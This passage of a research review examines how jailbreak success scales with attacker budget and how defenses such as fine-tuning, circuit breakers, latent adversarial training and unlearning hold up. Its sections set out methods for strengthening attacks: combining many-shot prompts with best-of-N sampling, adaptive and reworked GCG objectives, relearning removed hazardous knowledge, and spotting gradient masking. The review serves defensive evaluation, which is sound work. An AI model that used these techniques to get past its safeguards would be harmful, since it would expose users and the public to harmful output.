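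To test the idea, Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sequences from five known random processes. They then fine-tuned the models to favor one process and used examples in the prompt to bring back the others. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the priors but not what the models had learned about each process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted patterns stopped returning. Preference training changed more of what the models had learned about the processes than supervised fine-tuning did, but it also made every formula fit worse.

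Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction training had lowered the prior on harmful behavior, but with enough examples both versions still assigned a probability close to 1 that the context called for harmful behavior. They suggest that developers may spend too little computation on instruction training, relative to the original training, to change more than the prior. If so, instruction training left the exponent unchanged only because there was too little of it.

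The Bayesian account fits the results of Anil and colleagues well, but other formulas fit about as well. Across seven real models, the Bayesian formula's average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. On the small models, the Bayesian formula made the best forecasts from the first 5% of each curve. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The finding that "only the prior changed" therefore describes one formula's parameters, and another formula might divide the change differently.

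Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked the internal representation of a fixed harmful request in two small open-weight models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one example in the prompt, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily as they added examples, and at 16 it lay among those of benign requests. They interpret this shift as a temporary form of fine-tuning on the harmful examples, which happens as the model reads the prompt.

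The drift is clear, but the theory explains only part of it. The formula for the shift averages the examples' effects instead of adding them, so as written it explains the drift's direction but not its growth. Still, the result suggests why a better default answer isn't enough. The request may start further inside the region that triggers refusal, but the examples can keep moving it out.

### Training that flattened the curve

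In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the opposite of the earlier study. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. The attacks came from two sources, one with harmful questions and one in which the assistant insults the user.

Half of the attacks used the model's standard markers for who is speaking. The other half used invented labels, since a company that hosts a model can remove the standard markers from a user's text. Ackerman and Panickssery call this removal input sanitization. They tested it with and without fine-tuning, on new examples from both training sources and on harmful questions from two other sources.

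Sanitization alone flattened the NLL curve, and fine-tuning flattened it further, often completely. The combination worked best because it also raised the NLL at every number of examples.

The answers themselves improved just as much. The table shows the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate at the largest number of examples tested, which was 48 for most sets.

| Test set | Original model | Sanitization only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
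|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave similar figures, except that it found only 54% of the insult answers inappropriate with sanitization alone.

After fine-tuning against this attack, the model could still learn in context from harmless examples, at least on one simple task. It did as well as the original at inferring a rule about strings of ones and zeros. It also refused fewer acceptable requests. The main drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's answer in 53% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 22%.

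Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adding vectors to the model's internal activations to help it tell its own words from the user's. These interventions were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they disrupted normal behavior. Even building the vectors into fine-tuning didn't reliably beat fine-tuning on examples alone.

### What could explain the disagreement

The amount of data does not explain this result. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on about 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each. That is at most 33 million tokens, about a thirtieth as many as in the largest supervised run in the earlier study.

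The paper attributes the fine-tuned model's generalization to the invented labels, reporting that without them the model did not generalize beyond its training set. This is plausible, since a model that sees many formats is more likely to learn the general pattern of the attack. If so, the variety of the data matters more than its quantity.

The range of attack lengths is at least as good an explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested on attacks with up to 30, so most of their test range was longer than any attack in the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 49 examples for the harmful questions and 8 to 65 for the insults, then tested on 0 to 48, so few of their test attacks had lengths outside the training range.

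Research on a different attack suggests that the length of the attacks used in training matters. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models against the strings that GCG adds to prompts. Attack success rose with the ratio of the square root of the string's length in testing to its length in training. If the same ratio applied to many-shot attacks, it would be √30/10, or 0.55, for the longest attacks in the supervised test by Anil and colleagues, and √48/49, or 0.14, for the harmful questions in the later study. But optimized strings aren't examples of bad behavior, so this is only an analogy.

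Training range alone can't easily explain the results, though. If it could, the curve in the earlier study should have been flat up to 10 examples and started to fall after that. Anil and colleagues instead report a power law with the same exponent as before.

The models also differ in size. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is small, and larger models learn faster from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization worked partly because their model couldn't interpret the invented labels. On Claude 2.0, changing the labels had changed the intercept but not the exponent. But the model's size alone doesn't explain the flat curves after fine-tuning. The attack can still work on a small model, as the 96% for insults shows, and ordinary instruction training of the same Llama model had lowered only the prior in the Bayesian analysis.

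Ackerman and Panickssery also used a different formula, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the NLL without the constant K. Suppose a curve has C = 2, α = 0.3 and K = 0, and training raises only K, to 2. Between 1 and 48 examples, the slope of a straight line on the log-log plot would flatten from -0.30 to -0.11, even though α is unchanged. Some of the flattening could therefore come from a rise in K, which would still be good news because the attack would level off.

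### How far the flat part extends

The more serious doubt is whether the curve stays flat. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues describe a variant of their law that fits small numbers of examples better:

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(-α) + K

The curve is nearly flat until n approaches n_c, and then it falls like a power law. If α is 0.5, K is zero and n_c is 5, the NLL at 48 examples is 31% of its starting value. If training raises n_c to 500 without changing α, the NLL at 48 examples is still 96% of its starting value, so the curve looks flat, but by 5,000 examples it has dropped to 30%. Someone who stopped testing at 48 examples would wrongly conclude that training had prevented the attack, when it had only made the attack require 100 times as many examples.

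For harmful questions from the training source, one of four test sets, Ackerman and Panickssery's projection suggests that fine-tuning delays jailbreaks but does not prevent them. They estimate that jailbreaks begin when the NLL falls to about 1.0, and that the fine-tuned model would reach that level at around 256 examples. The original model was already giving some inappropriate answers at four examples, so fine-tuning seems to have multiplied the number needed by roughly 60.

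They point out that 256 examples would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the 8,192-token context window they give for the model. However, Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of about 128,000 tokens, so an attacker would have room for the 256 examples and several hundred more.

Prompt length is another reason to run longer tests. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared prompts of equal length that contained different numbers of examples. Attack success depended mainly on prompt length and rose sharply near 2^17 (about 131,000) tokens. The number of examples only changed the length at which the rise began. A curve that is flat up to 8,192 tokens, a sixteenth of 2^17, is therefore weak evidence about attack success near that length. Prompt length may also be a better unit for the attacker's budget than the number of examples, because examples were more than twice as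 long in the Claude 2.0 tests as in the Llama tests.

Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might change beyond the lengths they tested, but note that Anil and colleagues saw no such change with hundreds of examples on larger models. Those longer tests used models without targeted training, however, so they can't show whether the effect of targeted training holds at those lengths.

The claim that data-coverage training moves only the intercept is therefore too strong. A few thousand varied examples flattened the curve on four test sets, two of them from sources outside the training data. Such training plausibly flattens the curve over the attack lengths it covers and delays the attack at longer ones. Neither study tested repeated sampling. Hughes guessed that adversarial training on best-of-N attacks might also leave their exponent unchanged, but offered no data.

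To separate the explanations, a researcher could fine-tune several copies of the same Llama model, some on attacks of up to 10 examples and some on attacks of up to 49, with and without the invented labels. The researcher could then test every copy on attacks of up to about 1,000 examples, which should fit in the full context window. If each curve began to fall soon after the longest attack length in that copy's training set, developers would have to keep adding longer attacks to their data as context windows grew. If the copies trained on varied labels stayed flat to the end, broader training data would have achieved what the hypothesis says only removing a mechanism can do.

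## What training on internal representations does to the curve

The other half of the hypothesis is that training on internal representations flattens the curve. Circuit breakers are the best-tested method of this kind. Researchers have attacked them with up to 10,000 attempts per request and with successively stronger optimization attacks, but nearly all published results are success rates at a single budget.

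### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues' version, representation rerouting, needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful questions and answers written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for Llama 3, examples of correct refusals.

When a model that already refuses well reads a harmful question, its activations lead toward a refusal, so the harmful representation that the training should disrupt never appears. For such models, the researchers removed the questions and kept the harmful answers, so that the model had no request to refuse.

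Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run a harmful text through the frozen original model and the model in training, and record the activations of both at layers 10 and 20.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, counting negative values as zero. Call this the rerouting loss.
3. Run an ordinary text through both models and measure the distance between their activations. Call this the retain loss.
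4. Adjust the new model's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (-4, 3) have a similarity of 0. The model therefore has to change the direction of its activations to reduce the rerouting loss, since shrinking them leaves the similarity unchanged.

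The weighted sum at step t of T is

α (1 - t/2T) × rerouting loss + α (t/2T) × retain loss

where α is a constant. At the start, only the rerouting loss counts. By the last step, the two losses count equally. Training took 150 steps with 16 examples per batch, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The training had the intended effect on the few prompts that Zou and colleagues examined in detail. When the new model processed the beginning of a harmful answer, its activations from layer 10 onward diverged from the original model's, usually before it had generated a word of its own.

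Zou and colleagues argue that the defense should protect against unseen attacks, both because the harmful representation doesn't depend on the prompt and because an attacker has to keep the model producing harmful text through a whole answer. Every token gives the defense another chance to interrupt. If each token carried a 1% chance of interruption, only about 8% of 250-token answers would be completed.

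Training on internal representations doesn't guarantee a flatter curve. If every request had the same chance of being interrupted, every single-attempt success probability p would be divided by the same number, and only the intercept would rise.

### How latent adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training starts from a prompt x, a harmful completion and a harmless one. Sheshadri and colleagues treat the model as two functions, where f turns the prompt into activations and g turns the activations into an answer. Training alternates between two problems:

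Attack: choose δ to minimize loss( g(f(x) + δ), harmful completion )

Defense: adjust the weights to minimize loss( g(f(x) + δ), harmless completion )

The researchers capped the size of the perturbation δ. They perturbed four layers at once, but only at prompt positions, because perturbing the completion would have let the attack produce the answer directly. To preserve the model's normal abilities, they also trained on ordinary conversations or penalized changes in its answers to them.

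This method is appealing because a text attack can only work by changing the activations. If the model gives the harmless completion under every small δ, it should also do so for any prompt whose effect on those layers amounts to a small δ, even one nobody has thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues also hypothesize that training at this more abstract level can remove the circuitry behind a harmful behavior. They say their results support this idea but don't confirm it.

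Their strongest evidence comes from backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that make a model misbehave. They tried to remove known backdoors from five models without using the triggers in training. In one case, the backdoored model's answers scored -12.9 when the trigger was present, as rated by a separate model that judged harmlessness. Ordinary preference training improved the score to -8.7, and adding latent perturbations improved it to 2.7.

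The cap on δ limits this protection. A prompt that moves the activations further than the cap is outside the training range, just as an attack with 256 examples is outside the range of training on 49. The attack curve could therefore stay flat while an attacker's prompts remain within the cap and rise once they exceed it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this or try repeated sampling, but they did find by hand some prompts that still broke their Llama 3 model.

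### Ten thousand attempts

Hughes and colleagues ran best-of-N sampling on a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B that Zou's team had released. After 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for the ordinary Llama model. The small circuit-breaker model was about as resistant as Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant commercial model in the study, on which the attack succeeded for 50% of requests.

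The two Llama models may not share exactly the same base. The study calls the ordinary one Llama 3 8B in some places and Llama 3.1 8B in another.

Neither model has a published exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the ordinary model's curve rose too fast to follow a power law, and they didn't fit the circuit-broken model's curve. Hughes remarked that circuit breaking changes the exponent "a bit" but gave no number.

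A rough calculation suggests that the two models' curves differ in both level and slope. At 10,000 attempts, -log(ASR@N) is 0.65 for the circuit-broken model and 0.062 for the ordinary one, a ratio of about 10.6. If the models followed parallel power laws, that ratio would be the same at any number of attempts, including one. When Zou and colleagues sent requests without any attack, the ordinary Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 12.4% of them. Parallel lines would imply a rate below one in a billion for the circuit-broken model, but the measured rate was 1.2%.

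Treating those plain-request rates as the first attempt gives the following:

| | Ordinary Llama | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 attempts | 94% | 52% |
| Implied intercept a | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Implied exponent b | 0.38 | 0.21 |

By this estimate, circuit breakers doubled the intercept and nearly halved the exponent. The estimate is only rough, because a plain request isn't the same attack as a randomly altered one, the two studies used different judges and selections of requests, and the ordinary model's curve isn't a straight line.

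Even if the slope did improve, the training may have done something less impressive than disable a mechanism. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took. The circuit-broken model's ranking had unusually low correlations with the other models' rankings, which they interpret as a sign of "qualitatively different protection".

Dividing every p by the same number, or raising every p to the same power, would leave the requests in the same order. The low correlations therefore suggest that circuit breakers protected some requests much more than others. Such uneven protection can flatten the average curve on its own. Many requests tied for last place because the attack never broke them, which could distort the correlations, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had about as many unbroken requests, and Hughes and colleagues don't single it out for low correlations.

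Zou and colleagues found a likely source of such unevenness when they trained separate circuit breakers on six categories of harm and tested each version on all six. Each version protected well against the category it was trained on, and its protection against the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalized better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. Training circuit breakers therefore seems to require examples of most kinds of harm, though perhaps not of every attack.

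Hughes and colleagues also attacked Cygnet, a commercial version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defenses. With 6,000 attempts per request, the standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests. After they adapted the attack to Cygnet, it succeeded on 67%. In about 90% of the answers that the judge flagged, the circuit breaker had fired, but only after the model had given some harmful information. Hughes and colleagues counted these partial answers as successes, but a different judge might not.

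### Optimization attacks

In the original evaluation, circuit breakers looked very strong against optimization attacks. GCG succeeded on 44.5% of requests to the ordinary Llama 3 8B and on 2.5% of requests to the same model with circuit breakers. For an attack on the model's numerical inputs, the rates were 80.4% and 9.6%.

Those figures describe one budget per attack. The closest thing to a curve comes from a test on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that accepts images, in which an attack adjusted an image over 1,000 steps:

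| Model | No attack | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| With a prompt asking it to refuse harmful requests | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| With circuit breakers | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The safety prompt helped a lot before the attack but not at all after 1,000 attack steps. Those steps divided -log(ASR), the quantity used in the fitted curves, by 55 for the model with the safety prompt, 2.7 for the original model and 1.9 for the circuit-broken model. Circuit breakers therefore seem to have reduced the attacker's gain from those steps as well as the initial ASR. These two points aren't enough to fit an exponent, because one is at zero steps and zero has no logarithm.

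This result also depends on the strength of the attack. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the attack on numerical inputs against Zou's published models. It first improved the attack's settings without using more compute, then allowed 20 answers per request and counted a request as a success if any answer was harmful.

| Attack on numerical inputs | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
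|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better settings | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better settings and 20 answers | 100% | 100% |

Most of the increase between the first two rows comes from better attack settings rather than a larger budget, so a curve drawn with the original settings would have described a poorly tuned attack. The last row does reflect a larger budget. Its success rate is above 95%, so circuit breakers made fewer than 5% of the requests impossible to jailbreak. The judge's errors don't seem to explain this result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 flagged answers for both models and found one false positive, on a request where the attack had also produced other, successful answers.

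The same attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama 2 7B, so it can't show whether circuit breakers are better or worse than other training. It also requires direct access to a model's numerical inputs, so it is relevant to models that anyone can download but not to those available only through a company's interface. Schwinn and Geisler suggest using it as a sanity check, since a defense that appears to withstand an attack this strong has probably been tested badly.

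A stronger version of GCG, which needs only text as input, narrows that gap. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) changed the attack's objective to score whole answers for harmfulness instead of aiming for a fixed opening phrase, and kept GCG's other settings. The attack's success rate rose from 2% to 50% on the circuit-broken Llama 3, but only about doubled on the ordinary Llama 3.

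The difference between those increases suggests that the old objective was particularly ill-suited to attacking circuit breakers. A circuit-broken model can produce the opening phrase and then fail to complete the harmful answer, so the attack can fully meet its objective without getting a useful answer. Running the old attack for more steps might have raised its success rate very little, and the resulting flat curve would have reflected the weakness of the objective more than the robustness of the model.

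The new objective uses up to four sample answers at every step, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. The comparison also doesn't show how success grows with the number of steps. Geisler and colleagues show that a better attack can undo most of the measured gain, as Anil and colleagues feared would happen with improvements in the intercept. It is still unknown whether circuit breakers also keep some advantage in the exponent under the new attack.

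### Fine-tuning steps

An attacker with a model's weights can also fine-tune the model. The budget is then the number of fine-tuning steps, and a safeguard fails if a few steps restore what it suppressed.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. They applied two unlearning methods to Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model, each with and without latent perturbations. Gradient ascent acts on the model's output, making hazardous text less likely. RMU, from which Zou and colleagues developed circuit breakers, pushes the model's activations for hazardous text toward a random vector.

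They then retrained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two examples of the removed material. The table shows the best score each model reached on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent, after relearning | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with latent perturbations, after relearning | 55.4% | 40.0% |
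| RMU, after relearning | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with latent perturbations, after relearning | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Twenty training steps on two examples completely reversed the unlearning from gradient ascent in biology. RMU held up better, which is some evidence for training on internal representations. The difference in biology is about twice its standard error, with only three runs per method.

Latent perturbations helped both RMU and gradient ascent, mainly by lowering the score before relearning. In cybersecurity, RMU's score rose by 6.6 points during relearning whether or not the training had used them. For gradient ascent in biology, the score rose by 25.6 points without them and 28.5 with them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without latent perturbations and 59.9% with them. That percentage falls when relearning is slower,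 but also when the gap is larger to begin with.

The researchers measured scores after 5, 10 and 20 steps but reported only the highest, so their results don't form a curve. A real attacker could also use far more than 20 steps and two examples.

### The closest comparisons

None of these studies fits an exponent for both strategies on the same base model. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted six models, none circuit-broken. Ehghaghi and colleagues drew attack curves for ten models, but none had a defense that acts on representations. Canale fitted exponents only for adversarial training, and used the defender's compute instead of the attacker's.

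Sheshadri and colleagues provide the best comparison with a shared base model. They gave Llama 3 8B either refusal training alone or refusal training with perturbations to both its numerical inputs and hidden activations. They trained three models with each method, which few other studies do. The table shows the average success rates for four of their six attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
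|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone made the model easier to break with PAIR. Adding perturbations prevented this and further lowered the success rates of the other attacks. It also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 63.9% to 61.3%.

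On Llama 2 7B, the researchers also found that latent adversarial training did as well as R2D2 adversarial training or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model during training. But much of the benefit may not come from perturbing the hidden layers, because a version that perturbed only the numerical inputs brought the success rates of all six attacks below 5%.

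These tests ran each attack at a single budget, and it is hard to estimate the slope from success rates this low. The rates themselves are also uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes the judge flagged were false.

Zou and colleagues compared all three kinds of training on Mistral 7B. Averaged over plain requests and nine attacks, the attack success rate was 76.7% with refusal training, 31.7% with R2D2 and 9.8% with circuit breakers. Against GCG, however, R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers, with a success rate of 7.8% compared with 11.2%. The R2D2 model had gone through different instruction training from the other two, so its differences from them may partly reflect that training.

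The same study provides some evidence on whether the improvement comes from the training objective or the data. Zou and colleagues used the circuit-breaker and retain sets to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and stop the answer if they detect harmful content, without changing the model. On Llama 3, the average success rate over plain requests and four attacks was 32.6% without either defense, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers.

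Most of the improvement could therefore be achieved with the same data without rerouting any representations. The attacks didn't try to fool the probe, though, and an attacker who knew about it might do much better. If so, the probe's curve could rise steeply at larger budgets, even though attacks in this test succeeded about as often against the probe as against circuit breakers.

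## How a curve can look flatter than it is

The attacks on that probe seldom succeeded, but none of them tried to fool it. Any attack curve shows only how well one attack did, which is a lower limit on what a better attacker could do with the same budget. A flat curve can therefore come from either a weak attack or a good defense.

### A stalled search

Researchers first encountered this problem in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. Some defenses make the gradient useless, for instance by randomizing the input, without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the search fail however many steps the attacker takes.

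Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks that worked around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The study lists five signs of masking:

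- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than an attack with access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.
- Success doesn't rise when the attacker may change the image more.
- Success stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

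If an attack works properly, extra access shouldn't lower its success rate, because the attacker can ignore that access. Allowing larger changes shouldn't lower it either, because the smaller changes are still allowed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any image plain gray, so the classifier can do no better than chance. They recommend plotting success against the permitted change and extending the axis until success reaches 100%.

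The same thing has happened with defenses for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defenses, including circuit breakers. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had found attack success rates near zero.

The classic tests need care when applied to text, which has no obvious equivalent of turning an image gray. The closest is an attack on the model's numerical inputs, which reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers after Schwinn and Geisler tuned it.

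The access test is easier to apply, and the published results for circuit breakers fail it. GCG uses the model's gradients and, by Nasr and colleagues' count, makes 256,000 calls to the target (512 at each of 500 steps). It succeeded on 2.5% of requests to the circuit-broken Llama 3. Best-of-N sampling succeeded on 52% without gradients and with at most 10,000 calls per request.

That gap doesn't prove that circuit breakers mask gradients. Best-of-N sampling gives the attacker thousands of chances to get a harmful answer, and the two studies used different judges. Gradient attacks are also unreliable on text in general, because the attacker has to swap whole tokens instead of making tiny adjustments.

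Carlini and colleagues recommend checking a result by running the same attacks on a similar model without the defense. On the ordinary Llama model, best-of-N sampling succeeded about twice as often as GCG (94% against 44.5%). On the circuit-broken model, it succeeded about 20 times as often. So circuit breakers weakened GCG more than best-of-N sampling, probably because of GCG's objective, which Geisler and colleagues later replaced.

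Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not finished. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they mention a case that took a million. An attack curve is meant to measure how success rises with compute, so a rise after doubling isn't an error there. The test matters when the curve has leveled off and the researcher wants to call that level a limit.

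A stalled search also passes the doubling test, because more steps don't help it. Plotting the attack's objective for a few requests can help explain why the curve is flat. If the objective stops improving while the success rate is still low, the search is probably stuck. If the objective keeps improving but the success rate doesn't, the attack is probably optimizing the wrong objective, as GCG was against circuit breakers.

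Repeated sampling has no gradient to mask, but it can still stall if the attempts are identical. Zhang and colleagues discovered that one of their attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with the randomness turned off, so the 100 attempts amounted to one. The individual answers looked normal, so the researchers now recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. After they fixed the problem, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low ratio can also have a harmless cause, such as a filter that returns the same canned refusal every time.

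Repeating the plain request is a good baseline for any attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, gave three attacks that use fictional personas five queries per request against GPT-4o. All three scored 0%, while simply asking five times scored 7%. The attacks did worse than simply asking, but without the baseline, their 0% would suggest a very safe model.

### Switching and combining attacks

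An attack can also work properly and still be the wrong one for a particular defense. Zhang and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, with 100 attempts per request each. Without a defense, random changes to the text succeeded on 89% of requests and a method that re-encodes the request succeeded on 95%, so the two attacks looked interchangeable. Once the model had to assess each request before answering, the rates were 3% and 67%. (Only 24% of requests got an answer with operationally useful details under the second attack, which is still eight times the first attack's total.)

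A researcher who had tested only random changes would have plotted an almost flat curve and credited the flatness to the defense. No amount of extra sampling within that range would have exposed the mistake.

Attackers can also combine methods, and the combination can succeed more often than tests of each method alone would suggest. Using only best-of-N sampling, Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts per request to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they put a many-shot prompt with 100 examples in front of each request, they needed 274, about 22 times fewer, though the paper says 28. The many-shot prompt alone had succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, and best-of-N sampling alone would have reached roughly 51% after 274 attempts, judging by its success rates at 100 and 1,000.

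The combined attack saves attempts but not tokens. A bare request has about 100 tokens. If each of the 100 examples in a combined prompt also had only 100 tokens, 274 combined prompts would contain more than four times as many tokens as 6,000 bare requests. The combined attack is therefore far better for an attacker with a limit on calls, but possibly worse for one who pays by the token.

### The best attack at each budget

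What matters to a defender is the upper envelope of the attack curves, the highest success rate that any attack reaches at each budget:

best ASR(B) = max over attacks of ASR(B)

The envelope can be far above the curve for any single attack. When they allowed up to 100 calls to GPT-4o per request, He and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling succeeded on 54.5% of requests, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.5% and used 3.8 calls on average.

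The envelope also has a property that makes early measurements misleading. Suppose each attack follows the power law -log(ASR@N) = a N^(-b). On the straight-line plot, each attack is a falling line, and the best attack at any budget is the lowest line. As the budget grows, the lowest position can only pass to a steeper line. The attack with the largest b wins in the end, whatever its intercept. Here are two invented attacks on the same model:

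| Attempts per request | Attack A (a = 2, b = 0.1) | Attack B (a = 6, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 20.4% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 38.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.7% | 68.5% |
| 10,000 | 45.1% | 86.0% |

A careful developer might run a pilot with ten attempts, pick the stronger attack and spend the rest of the money on it. Attack A would do better in the pilot, so the developer would report an exponent of 0.1 for a model whose envelope has an exponent of 0.4 beyond about 39 attempts. Something like this could have happened with GPT-4.1-mini. Feng and colleagues found that the attack that did better on the first attempt had fallen behind by the fifteenth. Developers should therefore select attacks by their slope in the pilot as well as their level.

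To flatten the envelope at large budgets, a defense therefore has to reduce b for every attack, because the attacker will use an attack whose curve is still steep.

The envelope also depends on how the attacker divides the budget within one attack. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, studied an attack in which longer prompts raise the chance of success per attempt but leave fewer tokens for other attempts. If the total budget is B tokens, the request takes 100 and the added text takes L, the number of attempts is

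N = B / (100 + L)

With 10,000 tokens, the best prompt length L was about 1,000, which allows nine attempts. With 50,000 tokens, it was about 10,000, which allows about five. The attacker with five times the budget did best by making fewer, much longer attempts. A researcher who fixed the prompt length at its best value for a small budget, and only added attempts as the budget grew, would get a curve that was too flat.

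The size of this shift is uncertain. Shah and colleagues calculated the success rates from 100 runs per request instead of running each attack at its full budget, and their formula treats a request with no successes in those runs as unbreakable. This hardly affects the estimate for five long attempts, but 50,000 tokens is enough for 500 bare requests, and for those the formula underestimates the success rate. Some of the advantage of long prompts may therefore come from the formula.

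Even in best-of-N sampling, an attacker has to split compute between trying new variations of a request and collecting several answers to each variation. Most studies collect one answer per variation. Biroli finds that collecting more than one can use compute more efficiently, so the standard curve may understate how well this simple attack can do.

### Too short a range

Even with the right attack, a researcher may stop too early to know what kind of curve it is. Suppose that the measured success rates between 10 and 100 attempts fit both of these formulas:

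Saturating exponential: ASR@N = 0.45 (1 - e^(-N/40))

Power law: -log(ASR@N) = 6.02 N^(-0.4166)

The first has a ceiling of 45%, while the second continues toward 100%.

| Attempts per request | Saturating exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| 50 | 32.1% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| 300 | 45.0% | 57.2% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 87.8% |

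Between 10 and 100 attempts, the two curves differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. With 159 requests, the standard error of a success rate near 32% can be as large as 3.7 points, so a statistical test would not distinguish the curves in this range. At 10,000 attempts they differ by 43 points. A developer using the first formula would conclude that more than half of the requests are safe from this attack at any number of attempts, while one using the second would expect the attack to succeed on nearly all of them.

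At this range, which formula has the smaller error depends on noise, so fitting both and choosing the better fit doesn't solve the problem. Extending the range is a better check. Tripling the number of attempts to 300 separates the curves by 12 points, about three standard errors, and takes a small fraction of the compute needed for 10,000. If that is still too much compute, the researcher can report both forecasts.

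A curve can also look flat because the range of attacker compute is too low. Imagine a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, whatever the request. The success rate is 1.0% after 100 attempts, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63.2% after 10,000. The exponent b is 0.12 between 1 and 10 attempts, where the attack has hardly started to work, but 0.71 between 1,000 and 10,000. A tiny success rate at the end of the range suggests this problem, which a larger budget or a stronger attack can fix.

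A curve can also be flat because the attack already succeeds on almost every request. ReNeLLM succeeded on 99% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and usually needed only two or three calls, so its curve is level for nearly all of the range up to 100 calls. A plot of the success rate would make this clear, but a table of slopes alone could make the model look safe.

Plotting -log(ASR@N) makes differences near 100% visible again, but it also magnifies the effect of chance. Suppose an attack has broken 156 of 159 requests after 1,000 attempts and 158 after 10,000. The exponent between those budgets is 0.48. If the attack had broken 157 requests after 10,000 attempts, the exponent would be 0.18. A single judging error or a different test set could change the exponent just as much. When an attack is this successful, the researcher needs harder requests or should compare the models at smaller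 budgets.

### Giving every defense an equal test

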